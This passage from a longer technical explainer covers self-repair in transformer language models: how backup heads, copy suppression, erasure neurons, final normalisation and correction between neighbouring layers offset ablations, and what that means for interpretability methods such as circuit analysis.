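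*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over roughly 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. If layers only built on one another, neighbours should score around zero or above. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network. Each layer there undoes part of what the previous layer wrote, even with nothing ablated.

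This opposition is learned during training. In OLMo 7B, neighbouring layers showed no consistent sign of it 5 per cent of the way through training. By 21 per cent it had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then spread and strengthened.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of one layer's output reached the next, from none to double the usual amount. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition almost in proportion. When they removed the output, the similarity became positive, meaning that the next layer's output pointed partly in the same direction as the missing one. This reversal was strongest in the earlier layers, where there is almost nothing to repair according to a measure based on direct effects.

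The result extends compensation to parts of the network that the Hydra experiment could hardly test, but it concerns the direction of a vector, not how much of the missing layer's function the next layer restores. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that removing a layer's entire output puts the model in a state it never encounters in use, and that the compensation may be unrelated to the ordinary corrections. One reason to distinguish the two effects is that GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no systematic correction between neighbouring layers, yet researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2.

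### Whether partial repair changes the ranking

Rushing and Nanda think the main problem self-repair creates for interpretability is that it makes ablation unreliable. They are most concerned about circuit analysis, in which researchers ablate components one by one and keep those whose removal matters.

Researchers may still be able to find a circuit's important components despite self-repair. They only have to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, which doesn't require knowing the exact size of its effect. A few components also contribute a great deal while most contribute almost nothing, so the large effects should still stand out even if self-repair hides a large fraction of every effect.

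Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the figure from the Hydra experiment to make this argument in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a component added X to a logit and its backup restores 0.7X, removing the component still reduces the logit by 0.3X, which they consider a relatively large effect. Suppose three heads contribute 2, 1 and 0.05 logits. At 70 per cent repair, ablating them one at a time reduces the logit by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.015. The heads stay in the same order, and the second head's effect is still twenty times the third's. McGrath and colleagues had similarly concluded that automated searches would still have "some signal to work with".

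Evidence supports the premise that importance is uneven. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scored every attention head in six models by how much it contributes to a correct answer from the relevant passage of a text rather than from elsewhere in the text. In all six, a small number of heads had large positive scores and the vast majority clustered near zero. This result covers only one kind of task. The few strong heads are easy to identify, but a small amount of uneven repair is enough to change the ranking of the many heads near zero.

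Some evidence also suggests that self-repair leaves the ranking of components by importance broadly intact. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) calculates how strongly each component interacts with later ones in the intact model, where no component is compensating for a removed one. In five models, it compared these scores with how much knocking out each component damaged next-token prediction. Within a layer, the two rankings had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP components and 0.72 to 0.86 for attention, where 1 would mean identical order. At a correlation of 0.72, some individual heads could still be far out of place.

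A ranking of heads by ablation can be reproducible and still be wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablated each of 144 heads on a copying task and found nearly the same order on two separate halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. But if other heads always cover for a particular head, it will rank too low on both halves. The paper also compared zeroing a head before and after the step that mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer. The two sets of scores were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their top fives shared no heads. Zeroing after the mixing is a mistake, because by then the numbers no longer belong to one head, so an investigator can also get the wrong top five for reasons unrelated to self-repair.

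The reply works best if compensation removes a similar fraction of every component's effect, but Rushing and Nanda's own survey found that the fraction varies. In the example above, suppose that the rest of the model repairs 98 per cent of the loss of the head that contributes 1 logit and none of the loss of the head that contributes 0.05. Ablating them then lowers the logit by 0.02 and 0.05 respectively, so the head that contributes twenty times as much ranks lower. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that uneven repair can put borderline components on the wrong side of the cutoff, and that repair may be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts or with some tools.

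McGrath and colleagues remark that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, compensation most reduces the measured effects of the components that should rank highest. For example, the name movers write the answer, yet removing all three lowers the model's margin by only about 11 per cent.

Backup components are even harder to find, because if a component contributes almost nothing until another is removed, removing it alone won't reveal even a partial effect. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

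Heimersheim and Nanda compare backups to an OR gate, a circuit that gives its output if either of two inputs is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so ablating them one at a time finds neither. They point out that inserting them one at a time finds both. In a run on an altered prompt, where both inputs are wrong, inserting the correct value of either one restores the right output. The results differ because removal tests whether a component is necessary, while insertion tests whether it is sufficient. For an AND gate, which requires both inputs, ablation works better because removing either input changes the output, but inserting only one does not restore it.

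A single attention head can also compensate in a way close to an OR gate, without any later layer. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so if its attention to one position is suppressed, the weight moves to the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions, which have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If attention to the first position is suppressed, all the weight moves to the second, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output falls only if attention to the first two positions is suppressed together.

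In this idealised case the repair is complete, so no 0.3X remains to detect. The earlier components that directed the head's attention to those positions lose credit. Real positions seldom hold identical information, so the effect of a single removal should be small but not exactly zero. Edin and colleagues report such redistribution in all the inputs and models they tested, including Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen-2.5 models. They conclude that testing components one at a time systematically underestimates them.

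Even where the ranking survives, it may only help people who want to find the few strongest components in one model. An analyst checking a fine-tuned model starts with a component that she knows has changed, and it may rank far from the top. She may also want to compare the size of its effect before and after fine-tuning. If ablating it caused a drop of 0.4 logits in the old model and causes a drop of 0.1 in the new one, the component may contribute less than it used to, or the rest of the model may compensate more. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the self-repair of name mover 9.9 at first grew steadily during fine-tuning of GPT-2 on the name task, which suggests that compensation can indeed increase.

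## Suppression that lifts and normalisation that rescales

In the Hydra experiment, much of the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the top token's logit less after an ablation. The final normalisation can also limit the drop in a logit by enlarging what is left of it. The self-repair formula counts both effects as it would the work of a backup head, although neither restores anything that the removed component supplied.

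### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda describe a partial erasure like the one in the earlier toy example. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by adding −0.7x. Removing the early component also removes that response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. They call this anti-erasure because the ablation stops the later component's erasure.

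This compensation occurs only if the later component depends on the early one. If something further upstream drives both, removing the early component leaves the −0.7x in place, and the logit falls by the full x. The direct effects in the intact model are x and −0.7x in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether later components will compensate for an ablation.

Disabling the later component would raise the logit by 0.7x. An analyst who dismisses the early component as minor therefore assumes that the later one will not change.

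McGrath and colleagues had seen erasure in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In Pythia-160M, they resample-ablated head 10.11, just before the final MLP layer. They kept the 2 per cent of tokens on which that layer compensated most and, for each token, picked the neuron whose direct effect rose most. On most of these tokens, the neuron's direct effect was negative in the intact model and less negative after the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts. The selection may explain part of this pattern, because a neuron whose effect rises a lot is more likely to have started low. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit, so measuring only its total effect would have missed the neurons that opposed the head.

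Rushing and Nanda then ablated one late head in each of four models and measured how much of the head's direct effect each neuron in the final MLP layer restored. This time they used the 2 per cent of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. In Llama-7B, the top neuron restored 10 per cent of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40 per cent of cases. If that layer's 11,008 neurons had shared a complete repair equally, each would have restored less than 0.01 per cent.

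Such figures can make the repair look more concentrated than it is. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60 per cent of the neurons in the final layer hardly change, while the other 40 per cent change slightly in both directions and largely cancel out. Suppose the top five neurons restore 0.4 logits and thousands of others together remove 0.3. The layer then restores only 0.1. The Llama result also fits anti-erasure less well than the others. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the top-ranked neurons mostly had negative direct effects in the intact model. In Llama-7B, on average, only the first-ranked neuron did.

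The neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each of the tokens where self-repair was greatest. The most frequently listed neuron appeared for only 16 per cent of those tokens. Ten neurons drawn at random from the layer's 3,072 would include any given one about 0.3 per cent of the time, so 16 per cent is far above chance, but it is too low for a fixed group of repair neurons. Rushing and Nanda think different neurons may suppress different sets of related tokens. Holding the erasure neurons found on one set of prompts at their normal values may therefore not switch off anti-erasure on another set.

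### Copy suppression

An attention head can also produce anti-erasure, and researchers understand one such head in unusual detail. *Copy Suppression* examines head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit in the name task. On the prompt "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", which has already appeared. By layer 10, the residual stream at the last position therefore contains a vector that points towards "love". Head 10.7 computes a query from this stream that matches the position where "love" occurred, so it attends there and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

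The head's weights fit this account for most of the vocabulary. The researchers calculated what the head would write if it attended to one token at a time. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. When they gave the head an idealised input that predicted a single token, its strongest match was with that token in 95.7 per cent of cases.

To measure how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, the researchers built an ablation that deletes everything else the head does. It keeps the head's output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of those tokens, it keeps only the part of the output that lowers the token's own logit. The researchers then compared how far the model's probabilities moved under this ablation and under one that removed the head's direct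 effect entirely. On ordinary web text, copy suppression alone preserved 76.9 per cent of the effect.

Copy suppression accounted for 82 per cent of the head's net effect on the model's loss, the standard measure of prediction error, but only 45 per cent when the researchers added up the sizes of the changes on individual tokens, whether helpful or harmful.

In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary" by copying it. Head 10.7 attends to the name they predict and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses it less.

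*Copy Suppression* calculates each component's share of the repair by dividing the rise in its contribution by the total rise across all components after the name movers. For example, if a head's contribution goes from −1.5 to −0.9 while the later components together gain 1.5, the head's share is 0.6 / 1.5, or 40 per cent. The paper's figure of 39 per cent is the combined share of heads 10.7 and 11.10. The name movers' output makes these two heads attend more to the right name and the backup heads attend less to it, so removing the name movers raises both groups' contributions to the logit.

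The prediction of the token is only part of what triggers suppression. To explain why head 10.7 attends to the right name rather than the other one, the researchers split each name mover's output into the part pointing along the right name's stored vector and the remainder. The remainder mattered slightly more, and they could not say what it represents.

Copy suppression can also let one head take over from another. Head 11.10 suppresses copied tokens, as head 10.7 does, but it comes later and normally receives a residual stream in which 10.7 has already weakened the prediction. If an investigator removes 10.7, the prediction stays strong and 11.10 suppresses it more. The same mechanism reduces suppression of a token when a copying head is removed.

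The head need not have formed as a safeguard against damage. Head 10.7 improves the model's predictions on average, although it makes them worse on almost as many tokens as it helps. Removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from an overconfident model into an underconfident one. The researchers speculate that such heads form to restrain overconfidence, to correct crude copying by earlier layers, or to offset a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same vectors to read and predict tokens. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate vectors for reading and predicting. Pythia models were also trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't depend on it.

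General suppression of this kind may explain why some heads help a model to give a fact it has learned when the prompt contradicts that fact. Campregher et al., in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, find that these heads suppress copying in general, not just the copying of false claims, since strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. For instance, if a prompt claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a head that lowers the logit of "Rome" favours the true answer. But the same head may lower the logit of "Paris" if the prompt correctly mentions Paris. An analyst who tested such a head only on prompts with false claims would be misled about what it does.

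### How normalisation restores a logit

The final normalisation also contributes to self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda had expected attention heads and MLP layers to produce nearly all of it. The normalisation's effect can be calculated exactly for a last-layer head in a Pythia model, because no other component can respond to a change in that head.

Let r be the finished residual stream in the ordinary run, w the stored vector for the correct token, and S the size by which normalisation divides (written σ in the earlier formula for a logit). Leaving aside the constant that some models add,

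logit = r·w / S

Ablating the head changes its output by a vector Δh. The stream becomes r + Δh, and the model computes a new size, S′, from it:

new logit = (r·w + Δh·w) / S′

The product r·w equals S × logit. Similarly, Δh·w equals S × ΔDE, because the definition of the direct effect uses the ordinary S. Putting these in and subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

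If the ablation shortens the residual stream vector, S′ is smaller than S. The model then divides the stream by a smaller number, so the existing logit grows by a factor of S/S′. The lost direct effect grows by the same factor, but it is usually much smaller than the logit, so the rescaling adds more to the logit than it takes away.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which rescaling raises to 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so rescaling alone offsets 0.29 of the drop. At a ratio of about 1.034 the logit would not fall at all, and at higher ratios it would rise.

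This kind of repair does much less to restore the model's preference between tokens. Normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which is highest, and it restores little of a narrow lead. For example, a rival token might have a logit of 13, with no contribution from the removed head, and trail the correct token by 2 before the ablation. Afterwards the correct token's logit is 14.79 and the rival's is 13.26, a lead of 1.53. Without rescaling, the lead would have been 1.50. Normalisation repaired 58 per cent of the loss in the correct token's logit, but only 6 per cent of the loss in its lead. An analyst who also measures the correct token's lead over its closest rival is less likely to mistake rescaling for substantial compensation.

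Whether removing the head's output shortens the stream depends on the output's direction relative to the rest of the stream. If the stream has length 10 and the head adds a vector of length 0.2 pointing the same way, removing that vector leaves a length of 9.8, and the ratio of the old length to the new is about 1.02. Resample ablation would replace it with another vector of length 0.2, but if the replacement is at right angles to the stream, the length stays at about 9.8. If the original vector had also been at right angles to the rest, removing it would hardly have shortened the stream. Rushing and Nanda expect more alignment when the head has a large direct effect, since other components are then probably predicting the same token.

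They checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. From a million tokens of text, they selected the 2 per cent on which the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation.

Zero ablation can shorten the stream considerably because it puts nothing in place of the head's output. Rushing and Nanda remark that removing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 1.05. In the worked example, that ratio would raise the logit by roughly a quarter of a point, even though the removed head had been supporting the token. They observed such increases when they zeroed another last-layer head in the same model. The choice of ablation method doesn't always matter this much,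 and for one head in GPT-2 small all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor at its ordinary value during the ablation. The analyst can also run the ablation twice, once with the final normalisation factor held fixed and once with it free to change. The difference between the two logits shows how much the change in that factor contributed in her model and on her prompts.

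### Two estimates of normalisation's share

Estimates of how much compensation normalisation explains range from about 30 per cent to under 5 per cent, but they measure different things.

The higher figure comes from Rushing and Nanda. For each head, they took the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest and divided the repair due to normalisation by that direct effect. The averages for many layers across their models were around 30 per cent.

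This percentage is a share of the head's direct effect, although their discussion calls it a share of self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 0.5, the model repairs 0.3 in all, and normalisation supplies 0.15 of that, then normalisation has repaired 30 per cent of the direct effect but accounts for half of the repair. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, because uncapped values were often absurdly large. An average of 30 per cent could mean that normalisation repairs 30 per cent of the effect on every token, or all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the others. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists and matters, not as a precise measurement.

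The lower figure is for the neurons in Ahmad and colleagues' true/false task that switch from opposing the model's verdict to supporting it. In a Qwen model, for example, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −2.86 to +4.08. Ahmad and colleagues asked whether a change in S alone could explain this switch. Such a change would multiply each neuron's contribution by S/S′, which is always positive, so it can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one.

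They then calculated the most that rescaling could have added. For the Qwen neuron the ratio was 0.89, which would have moved its contribution from −2.86 to about −2.55. This shift of 0.31 is 4.5 per cent of the observed change of 6.94. It was the largest share in an audit of three neurons, one each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 50 pairs of statements per model. It also came from their strongest intervention, which pushed the true/false signal seven times as far past the midpoint as the opposite statement would. When they swapped in the value from the opposite statement instead, the largest share was 0.6 per cent. In half of the cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

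The two estimates have different denominators and apply the rescaling to different quantities. Rushing and Nanda measured its effect on the whole logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect on one neuron's contribution. Rescaling by a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but changes a contribution of −0.4 by 0.008. Rescaling can therefore restore a noticeable part of a lost direct effect while explaining almost none of the change in any particular neuron.

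The interventions also change the stream's length differently. Suppose a component adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 10. The stream's squared length is then 100 + 4 = 104. Deleting the vector reduces it to 100. Reversing the vector, as a swap with the opposite statement might, leaves it at 104. Reversing the vector and tripling its length raises it to 136. This is why Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletions, for which they too would hold the normalisation factor fixed. Their 4.5 per cent shows that rescaling does not explain the switch in the neurons they audited, but it does not affect Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ablated heads.

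### Correction between neighbouring layers

Erasure neurons and copy suppression lower particular logits, but one layer can also cancel part of another's output before that output affects any logit. Patrawala and colleagues found this kind of opposition between neighbouring layers. It rose and fell with the earlier layer's output, so the next layer depends on that output, as anti-erasure requires. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

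The average cosine similarity of about −0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer adds a vector of 4,096 numbers. The similarity between random vectors of that size has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so even a value of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero. Real layers may favour certain directions, which makes strong similarities more common. When Patrawala and colleagues allowed for this, a typical case of correction was still about three standard deviations from what independent layers would produce. If the two vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the next layer cancels a fifth of the earlier output along that output's direction.

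The cancellation is much more selective than this average suggests. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer's response to small changes in its input by a linear function, then used it to sort directions in the stream by whether the layer opposes them, strengthens them or leaves them unchanged. They examined the fifty directions along which the preceding layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for just over 15 per cent of its variance. Where correction occurred, many of these directions had a response near −1, so the next layer removed what the earlier one had added. Others clustered around +0.5, so the next layer added half as much again. Without correction, most responses were near zero.

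An analyst who compares two models at a single layer could find a new direction that the next layer largely removes. Ablating that direction might have little effect even though fine-tuning added it. Strengthening it is not a sure test either, because the next layer's correction grows with the earlier layer's output, at least until that output has doubled. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may be one reason steering a model sometimes requires setting a direction to as much as ten times its highest normal value.

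MLP layers seem to do most of the correcting, consistent with their role in the Hydra experiment and in anti-erasure. Their outputs opposed those of the attention layer and the MLP layer just before them, while the outputs of different attention layers tended to reinforce one another.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. When a model reads "202" at the end of "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might delete the wrong ones. They did not test this idea directly, but correction varies with context in a way that is consistent with it. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, they counted how many pairs of neighbouring layers had a similarity below −0.1 at each token. Line breaks averaged 12.4 such pairs, compared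 with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, also had high counts. In long documents, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context.

The opposition that emerged during the pretraining of OLMo 7B also emerged in two OLMo 2 models. Since it develops before fine-tuning, an analyst should expect a model that has it to show it both before and after fine-tuning. Finding it in the fine-tuned model is not evidence that fine-tuning created a new way to compensate.

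GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show correction between neighbouring layers, so backup heads don't depend on that correction. However, comparing whole layers can miss suppression by a single component. Head 10.7 opposes what name movers in layer 9 have written, but it is one of twelve heads in its layer, and the rest of that layer's output can hide its effect on the similarity between layers.

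Patrawala and colleagues suspect that the lack of correction in GPT-2 and Phi-3 is related to dropout, which both models apply after their attention and MLP layers. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout explains why GPT-2 has backup heads. The two guesses are compatible, because randomly disabling parts of a network would favour spare components and make it risky to rely on two large outputs cancelling each other. Neither group tested its guess by training the same model with and without dropout.

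## Whether compensation is switched on or always present

There are two accounts of compensation. According to the recruitment account, a part is inactive until another part fails, then takes over its function. Backup heads seem to fit this account, because they become important only once the primary heads are gone. According to the release account, the compensating part already opposes the other part in the intact model, and the ablation only removes what it was opposing. This account fits cases where an ablation stops an erasure, since nothing new starts up in the model.

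If compensation is a release, an analyst can look for the opposition in the intact model, and even a mild disturbance should produce a little compensation. If it is recruitment, she may find no sign of it in the intact model, and a mild disturbance may not trigger it.

### A line or a step

An ordinary ablation can't separate the two accounts because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues instead vary the disturbance by degrees, using the scale on which +1 is a component's normal value, 0 removes its signal and −1 inverts the signal. They call a position on this scale a dose. Between +1 and −1, they propose, a later component's contribution E to the correct answer follows a straight line:

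E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the later component's contribution based on information from other routes, and γ is how strongly the disturbed component's signal affects the answer through the later component. If γ is negative, the later component counteracts that signal.

Suppose own is 0.3 and γ is −0.2. In the intact model, the later component contributes 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Removing the signal raises this to 0.3, and inverting the signal raises it to 0.5. The table compares this component with an invented one that switches on when the dose falls below a quarter.

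| Dose | Fixed opposition | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 (intact) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| +½ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −½ | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| −1 (signal inverted) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Someone who measured only the intact model and the complete removal would see a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 in both cases, and would probably conclude that a backup had switched on. Measurements at the other doses distinguish the two cases. The toy functions of McGrath and colleagues differ in the same way. Their erasure function, f = −x, is a straight line, while their self-repair function jumps as soon as x moves away from its normal value.

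### The true/false experiment

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it was true or false. They took the true statements from a public collection of facts and made a false version of each by substituting another answer of the same type. They kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They then measured the average logit for the correct verdict, over several spellings, minus the average for the wrong one.

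In each model, a "core" of one or two neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Setting the core to its value on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 per cent.

They chose the other components from the weights alone, before disturbing anything. They included a neuron or direction if the tokens it most promoted or most suppressed contained a word for truth or falsity in any language. The core's output could reach 81 of these directions.

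To measure a direction's contribution, E, the researchers set the core to a dose, replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how much of the margin this removed. In the partner run, they set the core to the mirror-image dose. Later layers could respond to the replacement, so E is a total rather than a direct effect.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each direction's contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. The other 16, which they call relays, pass the core's signal on.

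The strongest counterweight is the Qwen neuron from the audit of normalisation, with a value of about −1.8 for own and −1.16 for γ. It is in the final MLP layer, so only normalisation and the conversion to logits come after it. In the intact model, it lowers the margin on true statements by 2.86. With the core's signal removed, the fitted line puts its contribution at about −1.8, and with the signal inverted, the measured contribution is −0.50. The neuron began to favour the correct verdict only when the researchers pushed the core beyond −1, past the core's value on either statement. Removing the core's signal therefore makes the neuron's contribution less negative but not positive. The same is true of many other directions. Ahmad and colleagues located the dose at which the contributions of 53 of them changed sign, and for 32 it was beyond −1.

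### How straight the line is

Ahmad and colleagues say that the 68 directions follow the law, but these directions passed a test of the slope only. The switch in the earlier table would also pass, since a line through its values at +1, 0 and −1 slopes too. The evidence about shape comes from the doses +½ and −½, which the researchers ran after fixing the lines.

If a counterweight responded as a sharp switch, a line fitted to its response at three doses would miss one of the half doses by at least 40 per cent of the response's range. For the four counterweights that the paper features, one per model, the largest misses ranged from 1 to 7 per cent, so their average response is not a sharp switch. But these four were among the best fits. Across all 81 directions, the lines accounted for 65 per cent of the variation at the half doses in Mistral, 80 per cent in Gemma and about 90 per cent in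 Qwen and Llama (out-of-sample R² of 0.65 to 0.91). For one fairly strong counterweight in Mistral, the line predicted no better than the neuron's average.

The response is not exactly straight either. By the paper's measure of squared error, joining the measured points predicted the half doses about four times as well as the straight line did, and a curve through the three fitted points did about six times as well. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test shows a smooth response, but not necessarily a straight one. They add that allowing for curvature barely changes the slopes, but this is weak reassurance because the doses lie symmetrically around zero, and a symmetrical bend hardly affects the slope however large it is.

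These tests also average over hundreds of statements, which could hide a sharp switch. Suppose a neuron switches on sharply for every statement, but at a dose of +0.8 for one, +0.1 for another and −0.6 for a third. Its average contribution would still rise gradually. The averages therefore rule out a switch with the same threshold for every statement, but not one whose threshold varies between statements.

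Beyond −1 the response levels off, and only ten of the 68 directions still follow their lines. The law therefore holds in the range between a component's values on two natural inputs, and an ablation can easily move the component's value outside that range. Mean ablation of name mover 9.6 did this for 40 per cent of prompt pairs.

Within the range, the law could explain some of the noise in self-repair. If an investigator replaces the core's value with one from a random statement, that statement may be of the same kind, which gives a dose near +1, or of the opposite kind, which gives a dose near −1. The component with fixed opposition in the table would then contribute 0.1 on one draw and 0.5 on another, even though its behaviour had not changed. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether this accounts for self-repair on tasks beyond the two they studied.

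### What the weights show

The strength of the coupling can be partly predicted without running the model. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector the core writes with the weights each direction uses to read the residual stream. The better the match, the larger the absolute value of γ tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. The match doesn't indicate whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with the direction's contribution in the intact model as with the size of γ.

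They take this as evidence that γ reflects a property of the trained network and not of their intervention. The evidence is less useful for deciding between release and recruitment, because a dormant component that switches on when the core's signal disappears must also read that signal, so its weights should match the core's output too.

The base versions of the four models show the same response in the same components, so instruction tuning didn't create it. However, two Llama neurons that clearly oppose the verdict in the tuned model do so only weakly in the base model.

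All these results come from one task and one answer position. The selection also favours directions with readable labels, so the 81 would not include a dormant backup that promotes no word for truth or falsity. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may therefore not hold for the model's other components.

### The name task again

Ahmad and colleagues also tried the law on the name task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already identified most of the components. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the partner prompt swapped the two names. They tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which the core's output can reach. This time a head had to have both a reliable slope and a bend no larger than the slope.

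| Head | Role | γ | Follows the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7 | Suppresses the name | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, not on the original list | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Suppresses the name | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
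| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

All seven heads that follow the law oppose the core. The coupling of head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, is seven times as strong as the next strongest. Across the ten heads, coupling strength correlated with how well the core's output matched the weights that form each head's query (r = 0.82), but not with how well it matched the weights for the other parts of attention. This agrees with the finding in *Copy Suppression* that the name movers' output changes where later heads attend.

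Head 11.10 failed because its response fell and then rose. When the researchers also controlled head 10.7, which comes between the core and 11.10, the response became nearly straight. A bend can come from an intermediate component, so it isn't by itself a sign of recruitment.

The law fits worst for the heads that most resemble spare name movers. Of the four such backups in the original study, head 9.0 cannot be affected by the core, 10.1 and 10.6 have slopes indistinguishable from zero, and 10.10 has a very small slope. Whether these backups follow the law depends on where the replacement value comes from. Ahmad and colleagues report that all ten heads have reliable slopes when they take that value from a disturbed partner run instead of an intact one, though the lines then predict the half doses less closely.

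### The case for dormant backups

Head 10.6 is a better candidate for recruitment, because its contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the primary heads were removed. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads already move names on ordinary text, so they have this ability but mostly don't use it in the name task. But two measurements are as consistent with a linear increase as with a sudden step.

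The dose scale may also fail to reveal a dormant head. Moving the core between its values on two partner prompts changes only what differs between those values, so whatever they share remains at every dose. Suppose the name movers write both the copied name and a general signal that some name has been copied, and this signal makes the backups attend less to the names. Both prompts produce the signal, so no dose would remove it. Zero ablation would remove it, and the backups would then attend more to the names.

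This is a serious possibility, because the experiments in *Copy Suppression* suggest that the backups respond to other information in the name movers' output besides the name. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their law doesn't describe a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. They write of such a component that "nothing here rules it out".

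The evidence for release is therefore good for many of the compensating components, especially the suppressing ones, but recruitment remains possible for a few backup heads. A more direct test would reduce the name movers' whole output in small steps, including the part common to all names, and record each backup head's response on individual prompts. Patrawala and colleagues found a nearly proportional response when they varied whole layers, but they measured the direction of the next layer's output rather than its effect on an answer.

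### Dropout and damage during training

The two accounts need different explanations of why self-repair exists. If dormant parts become active when another part is removed, something in training must have favoured keeping spares. If one part always counteracts another, and removing the second part also removes the counteraction, then compensation is a side effect and only the counteraction needs explaining. One suggested explanation of this second kind is that copy suppression restrains overconfidence.

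Dropout would favour backup components and may strengthen compensation in models such as GPT-2, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla and Pythia models were trained without it and still compensate.

McGrath and colleagues found the Chinchilla result puzzling because nobody ablates a layer in ordinary use, so the capacity to survive an ablation looks like a waste of parameters. They suggest that this capacity may help during training, when gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step, might occasionally break a working component. A model with a substitute would then lose less performance, as it would under dropout. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. Supporting it would require showing that components break during training and that substitutes develop as a result.

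They also mention superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, but they don't work out how it would produce compensation.

Rushing and Nanda found that part of self-repair comes from normalisation, which cannot detect a missing head. This made them doubt their initial assumption that all self-repair serves a purpose. They suspect that other cases may also be side effects of putting a model into a state that no input would produce.

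### Iterative inference

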